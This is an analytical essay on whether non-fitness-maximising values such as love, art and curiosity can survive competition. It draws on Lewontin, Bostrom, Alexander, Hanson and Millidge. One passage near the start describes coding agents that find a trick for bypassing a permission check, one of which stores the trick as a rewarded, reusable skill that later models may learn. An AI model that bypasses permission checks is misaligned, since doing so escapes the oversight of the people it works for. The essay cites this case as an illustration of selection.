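# Whether values that do not maximise fitness can survive competitive selection, and the role of slack

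## Fitness, selection, drift and slack: the ideas the dispute needs

Competition makes some ways of living common and others rare. Philosophers, students of evolution and writers on the far future have long argued about whether values such as love, play, curiosity or a taste for music can last when they put their holders at a disadvantage against rivals who lack them. On one view, hard enough competition eliminates every such value, leaving only the pursuit of survival and growth. Some reply that competition produced love and fairness in the first place. Others reply that a patient agent can compete as hard as anyone now and use the resources it gains to pursue what it loves later. Still others hope these values can last because of slack, which is room to fall short of the best possible performance and survive anyway.

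Suppose two kinds of equally skilled farming household live in a closed valley where all the land is already farmed. One kind puts its whole surplus into seed, tools and children, while the other uses a little of its surplus for music, which it loves but which brings in no grain. Children keep the habits of the household they grew up in. If the musical households raise one percent fewer children than they would without music, what happens to music in the valley?

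### What selection requires

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three requirements. Individuals must differ from one another (variation), the different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential success), and offspring must take after their parents in the respects that matter for success (inheritance). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* quotes and examines these requirements, and the valley meets all three.

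None of the three conditions requires genes, a point Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety emphasises. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applies the conditions to web browsers. Browsers differed, each version resembled the one before, and users abandoned Internet Explorer for Chrome until Microsoft issued Explorer's final version in 2022. He prefers the word "retention" to "inheritance" because the argument needs only some resemblance between successive versions, whatever its cause. For firms, Fresh Economic Thinking's *How evolution opens the black box of market competition* argues that entry and exit under competitive pressure are enough to produce what looks like optimising behaviour in the aggregate.

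| | What varies | How it carries over | What success means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | Versions of a gene | Copying from parent to offspring | More copies in later generations |
| Cultures | Norms, beliefs, tastes | Teaching and imitation | More people who hold them |
| Firms | Products, routines | Survival, expansion, imitation by others | More customers and capital |
| Software agents | Goals, skills, code | Copying, editing, training on earlier output | More copies, more computing power |

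Outside biology, inheritance is the requirement people most easily overlook. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes two coding agents that find the same trick for bypassing a permission check. One misbehaves once and keeps no trace of the trick. The other stores it as a reusable skill, earns a high score with it and uses it again, and a later model may learn it from the records of that work. Selection can act only in the second case, because the trick is kept and can be passed on.

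Firms and norms often grow or persist without anything like offspring. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) deals with this by treating Lewontin's recipe as a special case of a wider process, which depends on some variants persisting better than others.

The three requirements can also hold without producing any change. An example from the philosopher Samir Okasha, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also applies to the valley. Some musical households might raise many children who mostly give music up, while others raise few who all keep it. Musical families would then be large on average, and musical parents would tend to have musical children, yet music need not spread. For selection to spread a trait, parents who have it must tend to have more offspring *who still have it*. This matters a good deal for values, since people lose and acquire them in ways they cannot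 lose or acquire a gene.

### Fitness and costly values

From here on, fitness means the expected rate at which a variant (a gene, norm, firm or kind of agent) leaves copies or gains resources, compared with its rivals. Selection is change in how common each variant is, caused by differences in fitness.

Fitness is defined by the expected number of offspring because, if it meant the actual number, "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition and would explain nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, most philosophers of biology avoid this problem by treating fitness as a disposition, like fragility. A fit household may lose all its children to a fever, just as a fragile glass may never break.

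Average offspring counts can also mislead. The same entry compares an organism that has two offspring every year with one that alternates between one and three. Both average two, but over any two years the first lineage multiplies by four and the second by three, and the gap compounds. For this reason, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, measure a lineage's success by its long-run growth, calculated as the expected logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies each generation.

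A costly value is one whose pursuit lowers its holder's fitness relative to an available alternative. Whether a value is costly therefore depends on the environment. In the model of *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), copies of an AI agent choose between finishing a task and observing a rule of conduct. Circumstances then reward one of the choices, and the agents that made it leave several copies while the rest leave none. Because all the agents face the same circumstances at once, a lineage that always makes the same choice eventually dies out. The fastest-growing lineage divides its members between the choices in proportion to how often each is rewarded. If circumstances reward the task 70% of the time, a lineage grows fastest by keeping the rule in 30% of its choices, so keeping it at that rate is not costly.

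Lo and Zhao call the growth lost by missing that mark "growth regret". With the same odds, a lineage that keeps the rule 40% of the time loses about 2% of growth per generation, and one that keeps it half the time loses about 8%. Doubling the departure from the optimum roughly quadruples the loss, so a value that shifts behaviour only slightly may reduce growth very little. For a plain expense like the valley's music, however, doubling the spending may well double the loss.

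### What a one percent cost does

Let *c* stand for the share of fitness that a costly value takes from its holders, so that they have relative fitness 1 − *c* and their rivals have 1. LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection*, a textbook chapter on population genetics, works out what follows for two types that breed true. Only the ratio of the two fitnesses matters to their shares of the population. Each generation multiplies the odds, meaning the number of holders for each rival, by 1 − *c*:

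odds after *t* generations = starting odds × (1 − *c*)^*t*

Suppose that 99 households in every 100 love music and that *c* is 1%. The odds start at 99 to 1 and are multiplied by 0.99 each generation. Music-loving households fall to half the population when 0.99^*t* equals 1/99, which takes about 457 generations, and to 1% after about 914.

| Cost of the value | Generations until holders fall from 99% to 50% | Generations until they fall to 1% |
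|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,593 | 9,186 |
| 1% | 457 | 914 |
| 10% | 44 | 87 |

The decline is easy to miss at first. After 200 generations, 93% of the valley still values music, but between the 300th and 600th generations the share falls from 83% to 19%. Reducing the value's fitness disadvantage delays the decline proportionally but does not prevent it, so the pessimists' argument does not require a large disadvantage.

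How long 457 generations take depends on what is competing. At twenty-five years per generation, humans would need more than 11,000 years. LibreTexts describes a macaque infected with an HIV-like virus that has a generation time of about a day. After treatment began, a drug-resistant mutant went from undetectable in week 13 to the whole viral population by week 20, helped by an advantage far greater than 1%. Hendrycks expects that several generations of AI systems could pass within minutes. Even at one generation an hour, 457 would take only nineteen days.

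The rest of the dispute is largely about the assumptions behind this calculation. It assumes that the fitness disadvantage of music stays at 1% for nearly a thousand generations, however rare or common music becomes. If the disadvantage shrank as musicians grew scarce, the decline might stop partway. This would be a form of frequency-dependent selection, in which a variant's fitness depends on how common it is.

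It also assumes faithful inheritance, and even small departures from that change the outcome. If one child in every 200 from the unmusical households takes up music, and no musical child gives it up, music declines to half the valley and stays there, because converts exactly replace what selection removes. If one in 100 converts, music never loses the valley. Musical children giving up music would speed its decline.

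Learning complicates inheritance further. Lo and Zhao find that when learning works well enough, lineages that pass on what they have learned adapt faster than those that rely on selection alone, and lineages that also generate and test variants of themselves adapt faster still. But such agents move towards whatever standard they use to judge the variants. If that standard differs from what the environment rewards, more searching leads them sooner to variants that the environment does not favour, and selection may be slow to correct this. Householders who judged a way of life by the number of surviving children would drop music far sooner than the sum predicts, while those who used some other standard might keep it for a long time.

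The two kinds of household also share one niche, so each gains fields only at the other's expense. This would not be true if the musicians could live off hill pasture that their rivals had no use for. People in the valley also don't respond to one another, so no one hires the musicians, shuns the unmusical or prefers to marry someone who can sing.

Poverty is not on this list, though the argument often invokes it. A 1% disadvantage shifts shares at the same rate in a booming population as in a starving one, but the effect on absolute numbers differs. If every family in the valley were raising four healthy children, musical households could keep growing in number while their share fell towards zero. In a Malthusian condition, numbers grow until resources allow only bare survival and replacement. The average household then just replaces itself, so a kind that does worse than average shrinks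 in number. Once the rivals hold nearly all the land, every 100 musical households are replaced by 99. Darwin thought that every species, even the slow-breeding elephant, pressed towards such a limit, and that disease, predators and shortage of food were among the checks that kept numbers down.

### Two meanings of "value"

People on different sides of this argument often use "value" to mean different things. It can mean a disposition that helped its bearer's ancestors survive, or a goal that an agent pursues regardless of its effect on survival.

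In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a December 2025 talk, Millidge mostly treats values as dispositions. Affection brings allies who help in bad times, curiosity makes a learner explore, and anger leads people to punish cheats. He argues that all of these came out of Malthusian competition, so the claim that such competition destroys all values must be wrong somewhere. Several commenters on the published talk were thinking of goals instead. One distinguished caring about a friend for the friend's own sake (intrinsic value) from friendly behaviour that serves some further end (instrumental value), and added that people who cooperate only for such an end will turn on their allies once cooperation stops serving it. Another thought it a sleight of hand to call both things "human values". This reader wrote that corporations also have reputations and keep agreements,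 and that a world containing only corporations "would be a dead one".

Both meanings can apply to the same feeling. Selection may explain why parents love their children, but parents care about the child, not gene counts. People go wrong when they draw conclusions about one meaning from the other. A disposition that raised fitness in the past may lower it now, compared with the alternatives now available, so kindness could be a product of competition and still reduce fitness today. The reverse inference also fails. Hendrycks points out that lions and liver flukes behave as though they were maximising their fitness without intending to. So even if selection removed every value that lowers fitness, there might still be creatures that love things for their own sake, provided that loving them happened to raise fitness.

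### Drift and slack

The calculation for the valley leaves out luck. Drift is change in how common different variants are that results from chance rather than differences in fitness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates it with a blindfolded person drawing coloured balls from an urn. A large handful will have nearly the same mix of colours as the urn, but a small one may have quite a different mix, even though colour had no influence on the draw. In a valley of thirty households, a few bad winters could eliminate music or leave musical households with every field, and a 1% disadvantage would have little effect on the outcome.

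Slack is room to depart from what maximises fitness without being eliminated for it. Writers disagree about whether it is more than room for drift. Millidge thinks that in practice it is only room for drift. He argues that when there is no longer selection against departures from the optimum, traits drift, and since most directions away from the optimum are bad, the traits tend to decay into something nobody values. He is responding to an older argument that an agent with slack can leave the optimum on purpose and use the slack as it likes.

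## The view that competition removes every value that costs fitness

Some writers think that most of what people care about is in the same position as the valley's music, and that better technology will make the calculation apply more widely. The best-known statement of this view is Scott Alexander's long blog essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). The title comes from a poem by Allen Ginsberg in which Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, stands for something close to civilisation. Alexander uses the name for whatever keeps a system going when everyone inside it hates it and no one inside can stop it alone.

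### Sacrifices that competitors have to match

One of Alexander's examples closely resembles the valley. Rats land on a rich island and compose works of art until their numbers reach ten thousand, the most the island can feed. One sect then gives up art to spend more time foraging, and after enough generations no rat makes art. A sect that revived it would soon go extinct. He admits that real evolution is less Malthusian than this.

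His most exact example concerns a thousand fish farms on one lake. In clean water each would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1 a month. A filter that stops one farm's waste costs $300 a month.

| Farms that have disconnected their filters | Monthly profit without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 |
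| 400 | $600 | $300 |
| 700 | $300 | $0 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – |

Whatever the others do, a farmer who disconnects saves $300 and loses $1 to the farm's own waste. If everyone reasons this way, they all end up with nothing, when they could all have had $700. A voluntary pact doesn't solve the problem, because a farmer does best by being the only one who stays out of it.

Early and late disconnections affect values differently, a point that Alexander passes over. The first few hundred farmers disconnect their filters because it is profitable. They may care about the lake as much as ever, and they would gladly reconnect if a law made everyone do so. Once 700 farms have disconnected, however, a farm that still filters earns nothing, and the next disconnection makes it lose money. Farmers who hold out beyond that point go bankrupt and leave the lake. These bankruptcies select on values, whereas the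 earlier disconnections only stop farmers from acting on a value they still hold.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish people, and suggests that niceness could win if they were only 95% selfish. That would not be enough in the lake example, at least if it means that a farmer values a neighbour's dollar at five cents. One farm's waste costs the other 999 farms $999 in total, which such a farmer would count as about $50, far less than the $300 cost of a filter. Farmers would filter willingly only if they valued a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents or more, and even then they would go bankrupt if more than 700 of their neighbours were less generous and did not filter.

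Alexander gives ten examples of intense competition, including sweatshops, arms races and cancer, and finds the same pattern in each. Competitors can give up something they value for an advantage. Those who do so prosper, and the rest either follow or fail. Afterwards, the competitors' relative positions are about the same as before, but they have lost what they gave up.

Alexander argues that people still make art because four things have held this process back. The first is spare resources. He compares the present age to the period after a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, when the first animals to find it feast until their growing numbers have eaten it all. The second is physical limits. A slave owner who denies his slaves food and sleep gets less work from them, and a woman can have no more than one baby every nine months, however much her sect wants large families. Third, much modern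 competition consists of trying to please people. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to grow coffee that Americans will buy and pay wages that Ethiopians will accept. Fourth, people coordinate, whether through laws and guilds or by shunning cheats.

He expects technology to weaken all of these. Drugs could keep exhausted workers going, and minds that can copy themselves could use up any surplus very quickly. A machine that picks coffee would free the plantation from having to attract pickers. He grants that technology also helps people organise, but thinks coordination works only while the people coordinating hold most of the force.

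Technology is important to this argument because each invention adds alternatives, some of which will make it profitable to drop a value that was once profitable to keep. A plantation that can't find pickers without offering decent wages loses nothing by paying them, but those wages become a disadvantage once someone invents a picking machine. Inventions can also make a value cheaper to keep. If someone designed a filter that cost 50 cents a month, every fish farmer would run one out of self-interest. Alexander gives no way to estimate which effect is larger, and he chose his examples to illustrate the trap, so they can't show how often competitors avoid it.

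### Bostrom's two futures

Ten years earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a more guarded version of the case in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He attacks what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution has led from microbes to minds and then to science and prosperity, and so will probably go on leading somewhere good. He replies that the past success may have been luck. Even if life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, anyone able to think about the question would be living on one of the others and would look back on a long record of progress. His main point is that even a dependable trend can change direction, and he gives two illustrations.

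In the scenario he calls the Mindless Outsourcers, people learn to scan their brains and run them as software. These "uploads" copy themselves and begin to rent abilities they used to have, starting with modules for skills such as arithmetic and language and eventually including one that runs their personal lives. Modules built to a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, which creates pressure to standardise. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking are less efficient, like people who knit their own cardigans, and they lose out over time. The result could be an economy more intricate than any today, with no one in it whose welfare matters.

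Bostrom concedes that this may not happen. If a language module works well only with a mathematics module tailored to it, the most efficient unit might be about the size of a human mind. But he sees no good reason to count on this, because human minds may be efficient only for brains whose parts can't be copied or connected to other brains.

In his other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, minds stay conscious but lose most of what makes consciousness worth having. A liking for jokes, love, games, dancing and friendship helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but it may not help their successors. Perhaps endless dull work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure" will maximise fitness instead.

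If Bostrom is right, the leisure and rising incomes of people in rich countries today are weak evidence against this view. He argues that humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that their inherited desires do not maximise fitness in the world they now live in. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate all the sperm he could to sperm banks, and very few men do. Because people want few children, and children take about fifteen years to mature, the economy has been able to grow faster than the population. Neither limit would apply to uploads. A copy is adult from the start, and Bostrom thinks the number of uploads could double in days or less. Expansion into space could not keep up, because even at the speed of light, doubling the time spent expanding multiplies the volume within reach by only eight, whereas a population that doubles every week grows eightfold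 in three weeks. Unless someone limited copying, average income would fall until frequent copying became unaffordable.

Disequilibrium does not explain all of people's apparently useless behaviour, because their Pleistocene ancestors also did many apparently useless things. A common explanation is that these activities are costly signals. Only a healthy peacock can grow a huge tail, so the tail is a hard-to-fake sign of health, and a witty or musical person may likewise be displaying a good brain. This gives some hope that art and play could survive, because future minds might also need ways to show their abilities.

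Bostrom finds this hard to rule out but gives reasons to doubt it. Many extravagant displays in nature serve to win mates, and uploads can reproduce without mates. Kinds of proof that take fewer resources may also replace display. Professional lenders rely more on bank statements than on Rolex watches, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly could certify its abilities with little effort. This point is strong if minds are easy to read and auditors are honest, but display would still have some use where inspection is difficult or easy to fool. His last doubt is that the surviving displays might not be worth having. He writes that the signals of the future could be like a nightingale's song or more like the croak of a toad. At the potlatches of the Kwakiutl people in the American Northwest, for example, rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of wealth.

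Bostrom also describes two ways in which the agents he calls "eudaemonic", those that keep consciousness and its pleasures, could be outcompeted. They might lose all their resources and die out, or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing. He calls the second outcome a disaster too, because the fitness-maximisers would consume matter and energy that could have supported good lives. Someone who mainly wanted a flourishing civilisation to exist somewhere, for ever, might be content with it. Alexander thinks even that won't happen, since nothing in a blind process would make it leave one galaxy alone. Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents could protect their property in the long run, but he is not sure they would die out even in an open war over resources. Unlike competing plants or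 animals, they could form alliances, and some might reach a lasting agreement with the winning side.

Bostrom writes that his paper "will not claim that this is what will happen". He sees no strong reason either for or against assuming that evolution will take such a course by default, and he wants to replace confidence with agnosticism. He proposes a singleton (a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level) as the remedy if the bad course does turn out to be the default.

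### The shared argument, step by step

Alexander and Bostrom differ in tone and in confidence, but the reasoning they share can be put in nine steps.

1. Some agents lack a given value, or would give it up for an advantage. (Empirical)
2. Their copies, descendants or imitators mostly lack it too, and too few other agents acquire it to make up the loss. (Empirical)
3. Pursuing the value lowers fitness relative to an available alternative, and continues to do so however rare the value becomes. (Empirical)
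4. Nothing shelters those who hold it, whether a niche of their own, secure property or an agreement that binds their rivals. (Empirical)
5. Competition goes on for enough generations. (Empirical)
6. If steps 1 to 5 hold for a value, the share of agents who hold it falls towards zero. (Mathematical)
7. Steps 1 to 5 hold, or will come to hold, for every value except the pursuit of survival and growth. (Empirical)
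8. So almost all agents will eventually pursue only survival and growth. (Follows from 6 and 7)
9. A world like that would contain little or nothing worth having. (Evaluative)

Step 6 is the arithmetic from the valley example, and there is little in it to dispute. The argument depends mostly on step 7. Alexander accepts something close to it as the default, barring "an extraordinary effort" to prevent it. Bostrom claims only that no one has good grounds to rule it out, which is much easier to defend. His claim is enough to justify concern about the future, but not a forecast.

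Bostrom's most useful contribution concerns step 4. The obvious way to protect a value is to subsidise it, for instance by taxing outsourced minds and using the money to support whole ones. A country that did this would lose some productivity, and rivals that did not would outgrow it, so selection would act among countries instead of individuals. A government that foresaw this might cut the subsidy in advance. The strength of this argument depends on how much productivity is lost and on whether richer rivals can take what the country already has. A small rich country with safe borders can keep everything it owns even if its rivals outgrow it for centuries.

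### Races nobody wants, and rivals who don't mind them

The steps above cover two situations that call for different remedies, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated them in 2025. One is the negative-sum race, in which competition leaves every party worse off than some other available outcome would. The fish farmers are in such a race, since they all prefer $700 to nothing but have no way to hold one another to an agreement. If they found one, none of them would have to give up anything they cared about.

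In the other situation, good values put their holders at a disadvantage even when no one wastes anything. An agent may lose to a less scrupulous rival because it refuses to lie, spends resources protecting the frail, or stops to ask whether a plan is cruel. Carlsmith's extreme case is a rival with "locust-like" values, which wants growth and consumption for their own sake.

Suppose one owner on the lake breeds a fish that thrives in dirty water. This owner gains nothing from a filter pact and would refuse to sign it even if everyone else could be trusted to comply. The others could pay or force the owner to filter, but they could not appeal to a shared interest in clean water. Carlsmith thinks Alexander's essay does not distinguish clearly enough between this conflict of interests and a failure to coordinate among owners who all want clean water. The distinction matters in practice because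 better tools for making and keeping agreements would help a great deal with coordination failures and perhaps very little with conflicts of interest.

### Burning the cosmic commons

The standard example of a negative-sum race is an economic model in Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), in which a wave of settlers spreads between the stars. A "seed" lands at an "oasis", such as a star, builds a colony and launches more seeds towards oases further out. Whoever reaches an empty oasis first keeps it, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce property rights against seeds travelling at a good fraction of the speed of light. Settlers want different things, and each colony acts as it likes.

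The model has only a few moving parts. A colony that stays at an oasis for a time *s* builds up resources *R*(*s*), counted after it has paid for a launching facility. If each seed costs *C*, the colony can launch *N* = *R*(*s*)/*C* of them. Many seeds perish on the way, so let *A* be the number that must set out for one to survive a flight of distance *x*. On average, then, each colony founds *G* = *N*/*A* new ones. A full generation lasts *T* = *s* + *x*/*v*, the stay plus the flight at speed *v*. Hanson shows that the settlers at the very front will be those whose strategy solves this problem:

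make *x*/*T* as large as possible, while keeping *G* at 1 or more

Here *x*/*T* is the average speed of a lineage, including its stops. Some invented figures show why selection favours speed over numbers. A colony can launch 100 seeds after 100 years or 1,000 after 150. The next oasis is ten light-years away, the flight takes twenty years, and one seed in a hundred survives it. A patient colony launches after 150 years and founds ten new colonies, while a hasty one launches after 100 years and founds one. The patient lineage multiplies much faster, but each step takes it 170 years instead of 120. After 17,000 years the patient settlers have advanced 1,000 light-years and the hasty ones about 1,400, and the hasty ones have had the first chance to settle every oasis in between.

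The same reasoning applies to any frontier colony that leaves more than one successor on average. Its descendants could have left a little earlier or flown a little further without dying out, and those that did would have pulled ahead. At a stable frontier, therefore, *G* equals 1. Colonies grow a lot at the oases, but losses between oases are so large that the average colony only just replaces itself. This is a Malthusian condition, even though there are always unclaimed stars ahead. The first arrivals at Alexander's whale carcass enjoy a period of plenty, but Hanson's settlers never do, even though they keep arriving first, because competition to stay ahead uses up whatever they gain.

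So many seeds are lost in flight that one tougher seed is worth a great many ordinary ones. Hanson calculates that a million seeds able to penetrate twice as far are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones. If only one ordinary seed in a trillion survives the trip, doubling the seeds' toughness halves the exponent in the survival rate, from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶, so one in a million survives.

Selection works on the settlers' motives as well as their methods. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* quotes Hanson's conclusion that colonists at the leading edge should come to value mainly whatever keeps them there, and notes that this assumes no one has locked in other values early on. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), a plain-language version of the model, describes colonists who spend little on luxuries and neglect what happens to an oasis after their seeds have gone. Hanson still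 thinks they could find value, nobility and happiness in their hard lives, and he declines to guess what music or art they would favour. So even this model does not fully reach step 8. It predicts that colonists at the frontier will spend very little on values that slow them down, but leaves open what they might enjoy without slowing down.

The first settlers would presumably have preferred to go more slowly and keep more of each star to live on, so the race is negative-sum. In a mailing-list exchange with Hanson in 2000, Hal Finney argued that intelligent beings would be unlikely to launch such a burn on purpose, but that an ordinary colonising effort could evolve into one. Any agreement would also have to come early, because once a varied enough group of settlers is far enough ahead, those behind have little influence over them, even by means that travel at the speed of light. By then the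 leaders might not want an agreement anyway, because generations of selection will have filled the frontier with colonists who want to be there, and the race that nobody wanted will have become Carlsmith's other problem.

Hanson gives the whole set of assumptions at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants a million years from now. The assumption that settlers travel in short hops matters especially for selection, because it allows many generations in which faster lineages can pull ahead. *Space races*, a later analysis of rapid settlement, contrasts this with long-range colonisation, where there are few generations and competition might lead to different strategies. If a ship could cross between galaxies in one voyage, the founders' values might reach most of the territory before selection had changed them much. Hanson's 2008 version assumes that no such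 ship is possible.

### Do value and fitness come apart?

Step 3 is still unsupported. Alexander assumes that art does nothing for the rats' survival, and Bostrom assumes that drudges outperform playful workers. A critic can reasonably say that the argument assumes what it needs to prove. Rats that make art together might also share food, and workers who play might solve harder problems.

Defenders of the argument reply that what people value and what spreads fastest are different targets, so it would take a remarkable coincidence for them to stay together. They may go together under mild competition, but a process that pushes hard on one would not necessarily stop where the other is also high. *Moloch and the Pareto optimal frontier*, a forum discussion, argues that a wasteful society can become both more competitive and better to live in, but that as the waste disappears it approaches a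 frontier where more of one means less of the other. A contributor adds that competitiveness and the common good are more likely to be unrelated when agents can vary in more ways. Mathematically, two directions picked at random in a space of *n* dimensions have a typical correlation of about 1/√*n*, or 0.1 for a hundred dimensions.

This reply is somewhat weaker than it looks, because selection played a large part in shaping human values, so they are not a direction picked at random. A value can also be unrelated to fitness without being opposed to it. If music had no connection with grain, selecting for grain would not affect music. They conflict in the valley because music and seed draw on the same limited resources.

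The budget argument supports the pessimists more than the geometric one does, though its conclusion is milder than theirs. Alexander's slave owner gets the most work from slaves who have enough food and sleep and a little time to relax. Competition with other owners would push him to allow only the most profitable amount of rest, which is more than none but far less than the slaves would choose. Affection and curiosity could likewise survive, but only in the amount that is useful in competition. To answer the argument fully, a critic would have to show that these values are useful at about the strength people want them to have, and that no available substitute is more useful.

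## The view that competition produces and maintains values like ours

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, offers part of such an answer in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the text of the keynote mentioned earlier. Millidge starts from Alexander's essay and asks whether Malthusian competition has had the effects that Alexander predicts.

### What competition has left standing so far

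Plankton and bacteria live in conditions about as Malthusian as any on Earth, yet the ocean holds a great many kinds of plankton. If hard competition left only the best competitor, one kind should have taken over. Many kinds persist partly because a species that becomes common creates an opening for others that specialise against it. Millidge doesn't suppose that plankton have values, and an ocean could hold thousands of species that are all equally ruthless. The example therefore counts against the fear that competition makes everything alike, but it gives little reason to think that values such as a love of music would survive.

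Humans matter more to his case. Their values came out of the same kind of competition, so if such competition destroyed every value, humans would have none. Philosophers say that an argument like this "proves too much", because it would also establish something plainly false.

Pessimists do have to give up the claim that Malthusian competition always removes everything except the pursuit of survival and growth, but perhaps little else. Alexander and Bostrom need only the narrower claim that competition removes disadvantageous values. Love may have been the best way for an ape to raise its young, given the mutations that happened to occur, and could still become disadvantageous once a better alternative arose. Pessimists could also argue that love arose when competition was weak, but Millidge rejects this because he thinks cooperation is too advantageous to need such an explanation.

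Competition produced love in humans, so anyone who expects competition to remove it has to explain what has changed since then, or what will change.

### What affection, curiosity and anger do

Economists usually take people's preferences as given. Millidge asks where they come from, a question he had earlier approached through neuroscience and machine learning in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023). Part of his answer is a set of inborn drives, each of which benefited the people who had it.

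Most of these drives help people cooperate. A band that fights together beats individuals who fight alone, so competition favours whatever holds a band together, including affection. Anger helps by making people punish a member who takes a share of the food but avoids the hunt, even when punishing takes more effort than the food was worth. In Millidge's account, even envy is useful, because it leads people to resist a member early, before that member becomes so powerful that the rest can't object to anything and cooperation turns into obedience. Curiosity and play instead stop a learner from merely repeating what has worked before.

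He adds that many other mammals have something like these drives, and that cooperation has evolved independently many times. He therefore thinks human values are less specific to humans than people tend to think, and more likely to appear again elsewhere.

These functions are plausible, but Millidge gives no measurements for any of them, and plausible functions are easy to invent. Envy, for example, could wreck a partnership as easily as keep it equal. The evidence from mammals is also limited, because dogs, rats and humans have a common ancestor and may all have inherited affection from it. If affection had evolved separately in each, that would be much better evidence that competition tends to produce it. Cooperation does have many separate origins, but it can evolve without affection, as it did among the cells of a body.

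By "values", people usually mean something more abstract than drives, such as kindness, duty, honour or justice. Millidge thinks cultures make these values out of the drives. Children are born without them, so a society that relies on them has to put them into a form that children can learn. Each generation tidies and generalises what it received. Resentment of a particular cheat becomes a principle of fairness, and over many generations the process leads to philosophical theories such as Kantian ethics and utilitarianism. He regards liberalism and democracy as similar inventions that let large numbers of people who disagree work together, and he points out that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

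Industry and empire may explain that success as well as liberalism does. The account of abstract values also has a problem, because the more a culture generalises a drive, the weaker its connection with competitive advantage can become. A utilitarian who takes impartial concern seriously may send a tenth of her income to strangers who can never repay her, which is hard to see as a way of getting along with allies. Selection may have produced her sympathy, and teaching and argument may then have extended it well beyond the point where it helped her to compete. If so, the inborn drive could survive competition while the ideal that people built on it remains vulnerable.

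### Rules that stand in for calculation

Millidge argues that selection produces a dislike of stealing, rather than a creature that steals exactly when it benefits from doing so, because such a creature would have to think too much. Before taking a neighbour's hen, it would have to estimate who might see, whom they would tell, how the neighbour would retaliate, and how many favours it would lose over the next twenty years. The rule "Thou shalt not steal" usually gives the same result without the calculation. On this view, values are a "distilled heuristic" of the game theory of cooperation, meaning a rule of thumb that is easy to apply and usually right.

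The idea comes from machine learning. Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* describes two ways to find a good action. Direct optimisation works out the best response afresh in each situation, as a chess program does by searching through possible moves. Amortised optimisation learns from a large stock of past problems and their solutions, then answers almost at once. The learning takes a lot of computation, but that effort is spread over every later use, as a firm amortises the price of a machine over the years it runs. People do both. They act from habit when a task is familiar or they have too much on their minds, and they plan when a problem is new and they have the energy.

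An invented example shows when a stored rule is worth having. Suppose one in every hundred opportunities to steal is safe and would bring in 50 coins, while a theft on any other occasion would be discovered and cost the thief 1,000. Someone who never steals gives up an average of half a coin per opportunity, so working out which opportunities are safe is worthwhile only if it costs less than that each time.

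The calculation must also be extremely accurate. If a calculating thief mistakes one unsafe opportunity in a thousand for a safe one, those mistakes cost almost a coin per opportunity, about twice what the successful thefts bring in. The honest person then does better even if thinking takes no effort. So easy computation doesn't make honesty obsolete unless the calculator can also predict other people very well. The essay on optimisation suggests why this may be hard. Direct search has been very effective in board games, but it has struggled where there are many possible actions, chance matters and much is hidden. Millidge noted that the gap was closing. Dealings between people have all three features.

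Still, he accepts that if agents do become good enough at it, they would go on cooperating, and might have something recognisable as a civilisation, but wouldn't have values in the sense moral philosophers intend. They would always be calculating the best moment to betray their partners, even if the answer was always "never".

### The conditions for such values to evolve

Limited computation is one of six conditions that Millidge thinks these values need. The other five concern how agents deal with one another.

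They need roughly equal power, because otherwise a coalition can't restrain its strongest member. Millidge points out a large gap between being more powerful than any other individual and being more powerful than all the others combined. In the farming valley, a household twice as strong as any other still needs friends, since three of its neighbours could combine against it. A household stronger than all the rest together could take the harvest.

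Their dealings must also be positive-sum, meaning that both sides can gain. People want many different things at different times, so two people can usually find an exchange that suits both. Two agents that each wanted all the world's metal, one for paperclips and the other for staplers, would have much less to offer each other.

More surprisingly, cheating and deception must also remain a threat. Loyalty and indignation at lies are useful only where people can be disloyal and lie. If no one could cheat, Millidge says, the result would in some sense be utopia, but many human values would disappear because they would no longer be needed. Rampant cheating would be just as bad for these values, because people who trusted others would lose everything, so they do best where cheating is possible but people can usually contain it.

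Memory and reputation are what allow people to contain it. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of this problem, each party does better by cheating whatever the other does. Repetition can change that. Suppose an honest deal is worth 3 to each party, while cheating an honest partner brings in 5 but ends the relationship. If *w* is the chance after each deal that the two will meet again, honest dealing is worth

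3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*)

which is more than 5 whenever *w* is above 0.4. At a 90% chance of meeting again, honesty is worth 30 against the cheat's 5. Gossip helps further. If news of the swindle also costs the cheat 2 in lost business elsewhere, any chance at all of meeting again is enough to make honesty pay.

Millidge recommends forgiving tit-for-tat for repeated dealings. The player starts by cooperating, then copies the partner's last move, but sometimes cooperates even after the partner has cheated. He calls this the optimal strategy, which is too strong, since the best response to a partner who always cheats is to cheat from the start. But it does well among partners willing to reciprocate, and it resembles a simple moral code of being friendly to strangers, resenting injuries and not holding grudges for ever.

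The remaining condition is communication, which lets people make promises, settle quarrels and warn each other about cheats. Without it, they learn that a partner is dishonest only by being cheated.

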